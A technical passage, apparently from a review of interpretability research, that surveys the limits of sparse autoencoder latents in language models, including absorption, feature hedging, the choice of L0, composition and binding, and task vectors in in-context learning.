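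Members of the same team also informally tested steering on a few cities. When they replaced GPT-2's latent for Tokyo with its latent for Paris, the model's predictions for the city's country, language, continent and currency all changed. By editing meta-latents instead, they could change the language to French and the currency to the euro while leaving Tokyo in Japan and Asia. This suggests that meta-latents can have somewhat separate effects. But the researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. One edit that changed the country to France used a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", which is hard to explain if each meta-latent stands for a concept.

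### Latents that fire together

If dictionaries sometimes keep the parts separate, some latents should regularly occur together and mean something as a group. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched for such groups in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They used this ratio as the strength of the link between the two latents, and removed weak links until the largest connected cluster had at most 200 latents. Many latents ended up alone, but some formed clusters with a clear meaning.

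One cluster in Gemma responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantities. A central latent is active in all of these phrases, and two others distinguish "some of" from "all of". For quantities in between, the "some of" latent is stronger for "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of". The dictionary describes these phrases by mixing a few latents in different proportions, much as a factored dictionary would.

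Examining latents one at a time can miss this structure. In GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues found seven latents for the days of the week and an eighth that looked like a second Tuesday latent. When they studied the eight together, they saw that the extra latent marks weekday tokens that do not begin with a space. Similar clusters separate "-ise" from "-ize" spellings and words ending in "-ist" from words ending in "-ism".

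Latents that are active together do not always indicate composition. Another cluster separates the uses of "how", as in "How did you meet?" and "how difficult this is". Several latents in this cluster are active in ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you", perhaps because the model is uncertain which reading applies. A mixture of two readings differs from an object with two properties, although both appear as two active latents.

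Clusters become smaller and less common as dictionaries grow. Clarke and colleagues suggest this is because finer-grained latents can fire more independently. Another explanation, suggested by the calculation with colors and shapes, is that a larger dictionary has room to give common combinations their own latents. A second Gemma dictionary for the same layer, with the same number of latents but a lower L0 (22 instead of about 80), had a similar cluster for quantities with much more distinct categories. The model was the same in both cases, so the sparsity setting helped determine whether the dictionary mixed latents or kept one for each category.

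### Latents lost when an adjective is added

If active latents are a list of the concepts present, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate new latents without switching off those already active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 series of phrases. Each began with a sentence such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives. At every step, they compared the latents active on the noun with those active on it in the original sentence.

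Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the original latents. These losses grew with the number of adjectives and were often greater in deeper layers. The pattern was broadly the same across several model families, including Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some SAE designs force losses, as when a TopK SAE that is already using all its permitted latents must switch one off to activate another. But losses also occurred in designs with no such cap.

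SAEs can do better on simpler, artificial data. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations, which they built by adding up known, nearly perpendicular directions. When two features were present, the active latents were mostly the ones that each feature activated alone. Measures of this agreement were usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is perfect. The losses on real text must therefore come from something missing from the artificial data.

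One possible explanation is interference between overlapping directions. To simulate it, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of latent directions to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, this caused losses of similar size in some early and middle layers, but not the larger losses seen in deeper layers. Another possible explanation is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one. However, Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern as the others. Specific latents for whole phrases cannot explain all the losses either, since strings of five adjectives before a noun are probably too rare to have their own latents.

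A latent can be lost without the model discarding anything about shovels. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used the information. Other lost latents may never have concerned shovels. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after the article, and a latent for that pattern would switch off when any adjective separates the two. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually causes the largest loss. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who reads a set of active latents as a list of an object's properties, because the list changes when the object is only described in more detail.

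### Interactions between latents

The adjective experiment examines which latents are active. Another way to test for composition is to ask whether the effects of latents on the model's output add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents at a chosen token, removed random subsets of their contributions, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then tried to predict the output from a sum of individual effects:

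g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ (over the latents i in S)

Here S is the set of latents kept, g(S) is a score for the model's behavior, and θᵢ is the effect of latent i. The measure of interaction, SAR₁, is the share of the variation in g that the best such sum leaves unexplained. For example, if two latents produce a behavior only when both are present, and each is kept half the time, SAR₁ is only 1/3, because the best sum still explains two-thirds of the variation.

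Ma and colleagues tested six behaviors, such as copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Many SAR₁ values were small, but no median was zero. The researchers also replaced the latents' contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same subspace and had the same total. The original latents gave a lower SAR₁ than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures.

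This is evidence that SAE directions are better units than arbitrary ones, but not that they are atomic, because a random mixture is a much weaker baseline than a well-chosen factored dictionary would be. Low SAR₁ values also partly reflect how later layers respond to these changes. If that response were perfectly linear, SAR₁ would be zero for any set of directions.

Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes from 0.978 to 0.996. The pair terms mattered much more when Ma and colleagues combined latents to steer answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, raising the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. The effects of individual latents therefore predict the result of removing several active latents much better than they predict the result of steering with several at once.

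Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looks for interactions in the activations instead. Claflin proposes that a network stores both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". To test the idea, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from the latents' values. This second model has a linear part and a part built from products of pairs,

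Σ (vᵢfᵢ)(vⱼfⱼ) (over all pairs i < j)

where fᵢ is the value of latent i and vᵢ is a learned vector.

The second model reduced the error by 23.4%, but the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the improvement. The linear part does the same kind of calculation as the SAE's decoder, so a better-fitted decoder might achieve much of this gain. When Claflin trained all the components together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

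An experiment with formality and emotion gives more direct evidence of interaction. Claflin selected a component of the product-based part that responded strongly to whether text was formal or casual and emotional or neutral. Changing its value affected the model's preference for words like "devastated" and "totally" in a way that was not the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). This only weakly supports the general claim, because it rests on one selected component out of 7,500 and a modest significance level. Claflin also found such components hard to interpret, because the text that activated them most was largely punctuation and words like "that".

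### The binding problem

Whatever the size of these interactions, a sum of separate properties has a limitation that no amount of data can remove. Suppose that one activation has to represent a red square and a blue circle. In the factored code, it is

red + square + blue + circle

A blue square and a red circle give the same sum of color and shape features as a red square and a blue circle. The activation records which colors and shapes are present, but not which color goes with which shape. This is called the binding problem.

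A composed dictionary does not solve the problem if its directions are sums of their parts. The activation equals "red square" plus "blue circle", but it also equals "blue square" plus "red circle". An encoder that scores each combination by its parts gives all four the same score. This is the k = 2 case from the earlier calculation, in which all four composed latents are active and the reader cannot tell from them which objects are in the picture.

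To distinguish the two scenes, a model must therefore represent more than the sum. It could have a feature for "red square" with its own direction, in which case a composed latent would be a correct unit. It could use different sets of directions for the first and second objects. An SAE might then learn two latents for "red" with no sign that they represent the same color. Or the model could store the objects at different tokens and rely on later layers to retrieve the right one. Some latents that are active on a large share of tokens also seem to bind to whatever the current passage is about.

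This is a reason to examine what remains after a latent is decomposed. If "red" and "square" fully explain the direction of a "red square" latent, the latent adds no information about binding. If they leave a consistent remainder that the model's later layers respond to, the combination may be a feature in its own right. The 45% of variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained could include such remainders, but it could equally be ordinary approximation error.

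### Composed latents as a translation

Some defenders of SAEs reply that the difference between composed and factored latents matters less than it seems. They argue that the model does not use human concepts anyway, and that an SAE is meant to translate the model's activations into terms people can understand. If a dictionary has latents for red circles, red squares and red triangles, a researcher can work out what "red" does by studying all three, since they cover every case. Knowing that the model represents a red square would be useful even without knowing how it divides the concept.

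This reply could also justify going back to neurons. The values of all the neurons in a layer contain everything the layer represents, with no reconstruction error, and a researcher could in principle regroup them into meaningful parts. But SAEs were supposed to find the right groups. Composed latents are still a much better starting point than neurons because people can often tell what the latents mean. A monitor that only has to detect red squares also loses nothing by using a red-square latent.

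The drawbacks of a composed dictionary appear when the number of combinations grows. With a hundred shapes, "red" is spread over a hundred latents, and a monitor for red objects has to include all of them. If the model processes color and shape separately, it can represent a turquoise hexagon the first time it encounters one, but a composed dictionary has no latent for it unless enough turquoise hexagons appeared in the dictionary's training data.

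## Latents with gaps and latents with mixed meanings: the first-letter experiments

A monitor for red objects would be simpler to build if the dictionary had one general latent for "red", but such a latent can be inactive on some of the cases its label covers. For most concepts, these gaps are hard to find because nobody has a complete list of the texts that involve, say, deception. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore chose a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word.

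### The spelling task

They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Each word was a single token containing only English letters. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and trained linear probes to read its first letter. For each letter, they then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly.

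No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision (most words that activated them had the right letter) but low recall (they missed many words with that letter). In dictionaries with a high L0, it was the other way around.

In a layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, for example, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the probe classifies this word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

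To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues measured the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter S from a component of the "short" latent. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, which happens when a specific latent takes over the direction of a general one and the general latent stays inactive.

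Absorption may also limit what researchers can do by editing latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. In the best dictionaries, this edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Latent 6510 points in a direction the model uses, but its value does not reliably indicate how much of that direction is present.

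### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the model has a direction a for "animal" and a perpendicular direction e for "elephant", both of length 1. Every elephant is an animal, so the activation is a + e for an elephant. For an animal with no direction of its own, it is just a. In the dictionary we would want, both latents are active on elephants. Chanin and colleagues compare this with a family of alternatives, which in this example are:

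animal latent: encoder a − δe, decoder a

elephant latent: encoder e, decoder e + δa

Here δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On other animals, the animal latent has a value of 1, the elephant latent is inactive, and the reconstruction is exactly a. On an elephant, the animal latent has a value of 1 − δ and the elephant latent a value of 1. The reconstruction is then (1 − δ)a + (e + δa) = a + e, which is exact for every δ. If elephants make up a share p of the tokens and other animals a share q, the average sum of the latents' values is

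p(2 − δ) + q

This sum falls as δ rises, so an L1 penalty favors full absorption, in which the animal latent is inactive on every elephant token. (If all decoder directions must have length 1, the elephant latent needs a value of √2 ≈ 1.4 at full absorption, which is still less than 2.) In an SAE that caps the number of active latents, full absorption frees one latent on each elephant token to reconstruct something else.

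A "blue square" latent takes up an extra dictionary entry if the dictionary also keeps "blue" and "square". Absorption needs no extra entry because the dictionary has an elephant latent either way, so limiting the dictionary's size doesn't discourage absorption.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the derivation by training SAEs on artificial activations with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. They also found partial absorption when the general feature's strength varied. With both features at full strength, the general latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1, and when the general feature fell to 0.75, the latent was inactive. A weaker form of absorption remained even when 5% of the specific feature's occurrences lacked the general one, so absorption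 does not require a strict rule like "every elephant is an animal".

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers must distinguish it from ordinary feature splitting. One dictionary has a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Together they cover the letter, so neither has an unexplained gap. Chanin and colleagues therefore first collected every latent that clearly helped identify a letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. They counted such a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

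The absorption rate was higher in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0. The elephant example suggests why. A wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb a general feature. A lower L0 means fewer latents can be active at once, so there is more to gain from having one latent cover both the word and the general feature. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure leaves out words on which several latents share the absorption or the general latent is weakly active. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that layer, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

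First letters may be an unusually bad case, since almost any common word can have its own latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for gaps in latents of all kinds. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activated a latent and had it write 10 similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it. They did not give the model a description of the latent, because in early trials automated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate it. The descriptions were apparently too general.

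Most latents in a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. These latents seem clear to someone who reads only the texts that activate them. Poorly written test texts do not explain the result, because human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

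Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it was higher when L0 was higher. Absorption is also worse in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, and it could be one of the causes, but the test does not identify causes. The test also covers only part of each dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. High sensitivity also does not rule out absorption. A "starts with S" latent that missed only the word "short" would score well, because few of the new texts would contain that word.

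### Feature hedging: too few latents

Absorption requires the dictionary to have a latent for the specific feature, such as elephant. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that an SAE with too few latents has a different problem, which they call feature hedging, in which it mixes part of a missing feature into the latents of correlated features.

Suppose that an SAE has a single latent, which has a value of 1 when feature A is present and 0 otherwise. Feature B has no latent. The decoder bias, which the SAE adds on every token, can supply the average amount of B on tokens without A. On tokens with A, the squared error is then lowest if the latent's direction includes B in the amount

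c = P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

For example, if elephants make up a fifth of animal tokens and never occur elsewhere, the best direction for the "animal" latent is a + 0.2e. The reconstruction is slightly wrong for every animal, but the average error is lower than if the latent ignored elephants. The formula also predicts what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features.

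| Relation between A and B | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | c | Direction of the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | A plus about a quarter as much B |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A plus some B, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A minus some B |

Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem when features A and B were merely correlated. But if B occurs only with A, a second latent leads to absorption.

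Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the extended version on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts in the extended version. They therefore measured how much these decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference along random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

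They applied this to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse in the narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every dictionary had some. In one case, they added a single latent, which responded to references to CSS files (style sheets) in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files. This is what we would expect from hedging, since a general "rel" latent would have included some of the CSS feature. The overall measure is less specific than this example because it counts changes both towards and away from the new latents.

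Larger dictionaries make absorption worse but reduce hedging, and smaller ones do the opposite.

### Mixing caused by the wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if it is allowed to use too few latents at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) constructed artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and with an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct.

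When L0 is too low, some of the features present have no active latent to represent them. As in hedging, the SAE can reduce its error by adding some of each missing feature to the latents of features that tend to occur with it. It also subtracts features from the latents of features they tend not to occur with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent with a negative component of "Harry Potter".

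These mixtures lower the loss. At an L0 of 5, the dictionary of mixtures had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss. In a smaller model with an average of two active features, they started training from the true dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and the latents became mixtures.

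This result undermines a standard way to compare SAE designs: plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. On the artificial data, the true dictionary would do worse in this comparison whenever L0 was below 11. The result is also a counterexample to the assumption that the dictionary that best describes activations at a given sparsity is the one the model uses.

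Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 without knowing the true features by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. This similarity is higher when latents contain parts of the same features, and on the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, they found similar patterns in the decoder, and the L0 chosen by their method also gave the best results for probes that use a few latents. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

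The two measures agree, which is encouraging, but neither involves known features. It is also unclear whether a language model has one correct L0. In the first-letter experiments, latents for many letters worked best at an L0 of about 30–50, but latents for rare letters such as Z worked best at the lowest L0 tested. When the right L0 is unknown, starting too high seems safer than starting too low. In the artificial data, SAEs that began at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, while those that began at 2 did not fully recover.

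### When full recovery is possible

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which an SAE provably recovers every feature. In their setting, the features are independent, and each is zero with probability S and positive otherwise. The activation stores the features in superposition, and no two feature directions have a positive overlap. The SAE has at least as many latents as features, uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and has no biases or sparsity penalty.

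According to the theorem, as S approaches 1, a dictionary of the true directions minimizes the reconstruction loss, and the latents give the exact value of every feature. If there are exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. This holds because when features are extremely rare, almost every non-zero activation contains only one of them, and the ReLU removes any false readings of the others.

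When several features are active at once, an SAE's latents can understate their values or miss them entirely. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, if the features have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first latent computes 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3. The second gets 0, and the third gets −0.3, which becomes 0. The SAE therefore detects one weak feature instead of three.

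No method could avoid all of this loss, because equal amounts of the three features cancel, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. A slower method that searched for the best combination could at least find those values, but the SAE misses them because its encoder computes each latent in a single step.

Cui and colleagues conclude that, under realistic conditions, SAEs can only approximate a model's features. This goes somewhat beyond their theorem, which shows that extreme sparsity is enough for full recovery in a simplified SAE, but not that every SAE needs it. Still, language is unlikely to be that sparse. If "elephant" always comes with "animal", the features are not independent, and at least two are active on every elephant token.

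### Mixing and duplication among the most active latents

Most evaluations of SAEs give each latent the same weight, but a few latents account for a disproportionate share of the activity. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied more than 600 SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 latents or more. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents made up 7.8% of the total activity on a token. Zhang and Wang argue that latents can serve as "atomic interpretable units" only if, among other conditions, each has one meaning and no two have the same meaning. They tested whether the most dominant latents, those with the largest average share of the activity, meet these conditions as well as the others do.

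A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples. Another model then used the description to rank three texts by the latent's value, which was low on one, medium on another and high on the third. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest (guessing would give about 17%). Accuracy was lower for the dominant quarter in 65% of the SAEs. This deficit was largest in BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points, and JumpReLU SAEs had none.

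An average difference of 2.3 points is small. The overall level of the scores perhaps matters more, since the descriptions failed to predict the order more than a third of the time even for less dominant latents. Some of these failures may come from poor descriptions rather than mixed meanings. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but they define dominance by the latents' values, not by their effects on the output.

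The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Some near-duplicates divide a direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessive forms such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Yet when the researchers added each latent's direction to the activation in contexts where neither latent was active, the effects on the output were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. Counting these latents as two units would probably overstate the number of directions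 the model distinguishes. Like this pair, 21.5% of all near-duplicate pairs were active on largely separate tokens. In another 15.3%, one latent's tokens lay mostly within the other's, which is compatible with absorption.

### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested portions must each reconstruct the input, are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. If a small portion contains the animal latent but not the elephant latent, that portion's error increases when the animal latent fails to fire on elephants. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarizes benchmark results for Gemma-2-2B in which this design substantially reduced absorption, splitting and composition, with competitive reconstruction. The extra reconstructions require more computation during training, and the latents can still be redundant, composed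 or different from one training run to the next. To make them more consistent, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a series of Matryoshka SAEs and kept the latents that most affected the model's predictions each time. Reusing the encoder directions of the 197 latents that remained at the end improved several benchmark scores.

The smallest portions of a Matryoshka dictionary are effectively narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In their hedging study, Chanin and colleagues try to balance hedging against absorption. Hedging adds some of "elephant" to the animal latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the right mixture should cancel out. On artificial data, they made the two cancel almost perfectly by giving the small portion's error a quarter of the weight of the full dictionary's. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave each portion about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one, and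 the resulting SAE did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, including probing with a few latents. But a single weight cannot always balance all the features in a dictionary. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows in Matryoshka SAEs too.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE by assigning specific latents to general "parent" latents and allowing a specific latent to be active only when its parent is. If an elephant latent is assigned to an animal latent, the animal latent must be active whenever the elephant latent is. In GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, this design did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, reconstructed activations better, and did slightly worse on composition.

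The rule produces many dead latents, because a latent cannot activate if its parent never does. It also does not ensure that a latent and its parent are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" that was active only where a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active. They added a loss term to encourage shared meaning, but some pairs still fail their test for it.

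Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted SAE, which keeps the structure of the dictionary but changes the reconstruction error to give less weight to activation dimensions in which many features overlap. Since the true features are unknown, they estimate the overlap from variance, assuming that dimensions with higher variance contain fewer features. In Pythia-160M, this raised the average score for how well automated descriptions predict the latents' activity by 3.8 percentage points. Training puts less pressure on the SAE to reconstruct the dimensions with low weights, although on artificial data the overall error was similar to that of an ordinary SAE. The method also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. The higher scores show that the latents became easier to describe, but a latent that absorbs or mixes features can also be easy to describe.

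## Operators spread across many latents: the task vectors of in-context learning

First letters, animals and colors are content because they describe what a text contains. A language model also has to represent what to do with content. After the word "France", it may need to name the capital, translate the word into Spanish or continue a sentence about wine, and its activations must determine which. An operator is a direction that changes what later layers do with other content. Adding a "Paris" direction to an activation should make the model mention Paris in almost any prompt. A "give the capital" direction should instead produce "Paris" after "France" and "Tokyo" after "Japan", so researchers cannot recognize an operator by a fixed output.

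### How researchers extract a task vector

Operators are easiest to study through in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it predicts "slow". Two teams independently found that models condense such a task into a vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) calls it a task vector, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls it a function vector.

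The simplest way to extract a task vector is to write many prompts that demonstrate the same task with different words, record the activation at the last token of each prompt at one layer, and average these activations. Averaging shrinks the contributions of particular words and keeps whatever the prompts have in common. Researchers then add the average to the activation of a new prompt that contains no examples. When Todd and colleagues did this for an antonym task at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

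They obtained a stronger vector from the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a task. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

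Todd and colleagues tested the vectors mainly on six tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, using only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J was right 5.5% of the time, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it brings performance close to the level with examples and above the level without them. By this standard, the Llama vectors come close and the GPT-J vectors fall well short. But the vectors do not depend on the format of the examples. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

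Antonyms also show that such a vector does more than shift one word's representation to another's. If a fixed offset v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, so 2v would have to be zero. The vector must instead trigger a computation in later layers, which would explain why its effect drops sharply when researchers add it late in the model. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the kind of words a task produces, but that this information alone cannot reproduce their effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise reports that function vectors can steer tasks that the logit lens does not decode. (The logit lens reads an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one.)

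A task vector has a clear causal effect, but it may have several parts from the start. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

### Why ordinary encoding fails

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied which latents make up a task vector. They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, an open model with 18 layers, and trained their own SAEs for it. Their 23 tasks included translation, changes of tense, factual questions and picking an item from a list. For each task, they averaged the residual stream at the arrows in layer 12, one of the middle layers where task vectors have the strongest effects.

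When they passed these vectors through the SAE, more than ten latents were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The reconstructions affected the model's predictions noticeably less than the original vectors did. They then tried sparse optimization, which skips the encoder and searches directly for the best reconstruction from a few latents. This also failed to preserve the vectors' effect, with targets of both 5 and 20 latents.

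Part of the problem is that an SAE learns from the activations of single tokens, whereas a task vector is an average of many such activations. If 16 prompts each activate a different content latent with a value of 1, their average contains all 16 latents at 1/16 each, a combination no single token would produce.

An operator can also be spread out in its own right. Consider a direction that 100 perpendicular latents share equally:

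v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀) / 10

Here each d is a decoder direction of length 1, so v also has length 1. Its cosine similarity with each latent is 0.1, so a search for the latent most like the operator finds no close match. Ten latents recover 10 × 0.1² = 10% of its squared length, and recovering 90% takes 90 latents. An SAE with activation thresholds may lose the operator. If v is present with a strength of 5, each latent gets a score of 0.5, so with thresholds of 1 none of them becomes active and the whole operator ends up in the reconstruction error.

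### Task-vector cleaning and the executor latents

Kharlapenko and colleagues developed an algorithm, task vector cleaning, that selects latents by their effect on the model's answers. It starts from the latent values that the SAE assigns to the task vector. At each step, it decodes the current values θ into a vector, adds this vector at the arrow in prompts without examples, and adjusts θ to reduce

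L(θ) = prediction loss on the correct answers + λ‖θ‖₁

The researchers fitted θ on 24 word pairs and evaluated it on another 24. In Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3 and two sizes of Gemma 2, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active latents while preserving the task vector's effect. The cleaned vector often worked better than the original. The method worked best with SAEs that had a higher L0.

Neither term of this loss measures how close the cleaned vector is to the original. Cleaning therefore finds a few latents that can produce the behavior, but these need not be the latents that make up the task vector. Cleaning also has an advantage in the comparison with sparse optimization, because only cleaning optimizes the quantity the researchers compare.

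Kharlapenko and colleagues call some of the remaining latents executors. In ordinary text, an executor is most active on the token just before the model has to complete the executor's task. The antonym executor is active on "and" in "hot and cold", and another is active just before the English translation in "joie de vivre (joy of life)". In prompts with examples, 89.8% of the executors' activation falls on the arrows. When the researchers steered with one executor at a time, most executors improved exactly one task, except within groups of similar tasks. Some translation tasks share a general translation latent and need another latent to specify the language.

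A second group of latents, called detectors, was found by searching for latents that influence the executors. Detectors activate when an example has just completed a task, and 96.8% of their activation falls on the answers in the examples. For most tasks, removing the detector made the matching executor substantially less active. The link between detector and executor was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and forming gerunds.

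### How far cleaning rescues the latents as units

The best evidence for the executors is the ordinary text that activates them. The cleaning procedure never used this text, so it did not force a latent that improves antonym prompts to respond to "between fresh and traditional" as well. Detectors also influence executors, as one would expect if these latents were steps in a computation.

However, single executors could only partly replace full task vectors. The main chart makes steering effects look more specific than they are, because the researchers rescaled the results for each task, set small values to zero and left out latents with weak effects. When they subtracted latents in prompts with many examples, the damage was much less specific to one task, and latents without a clear task also caused substantial damage. They did not run the cleaning algorithm on random directions, which would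 have shown how much of its success depends on the dictionary.

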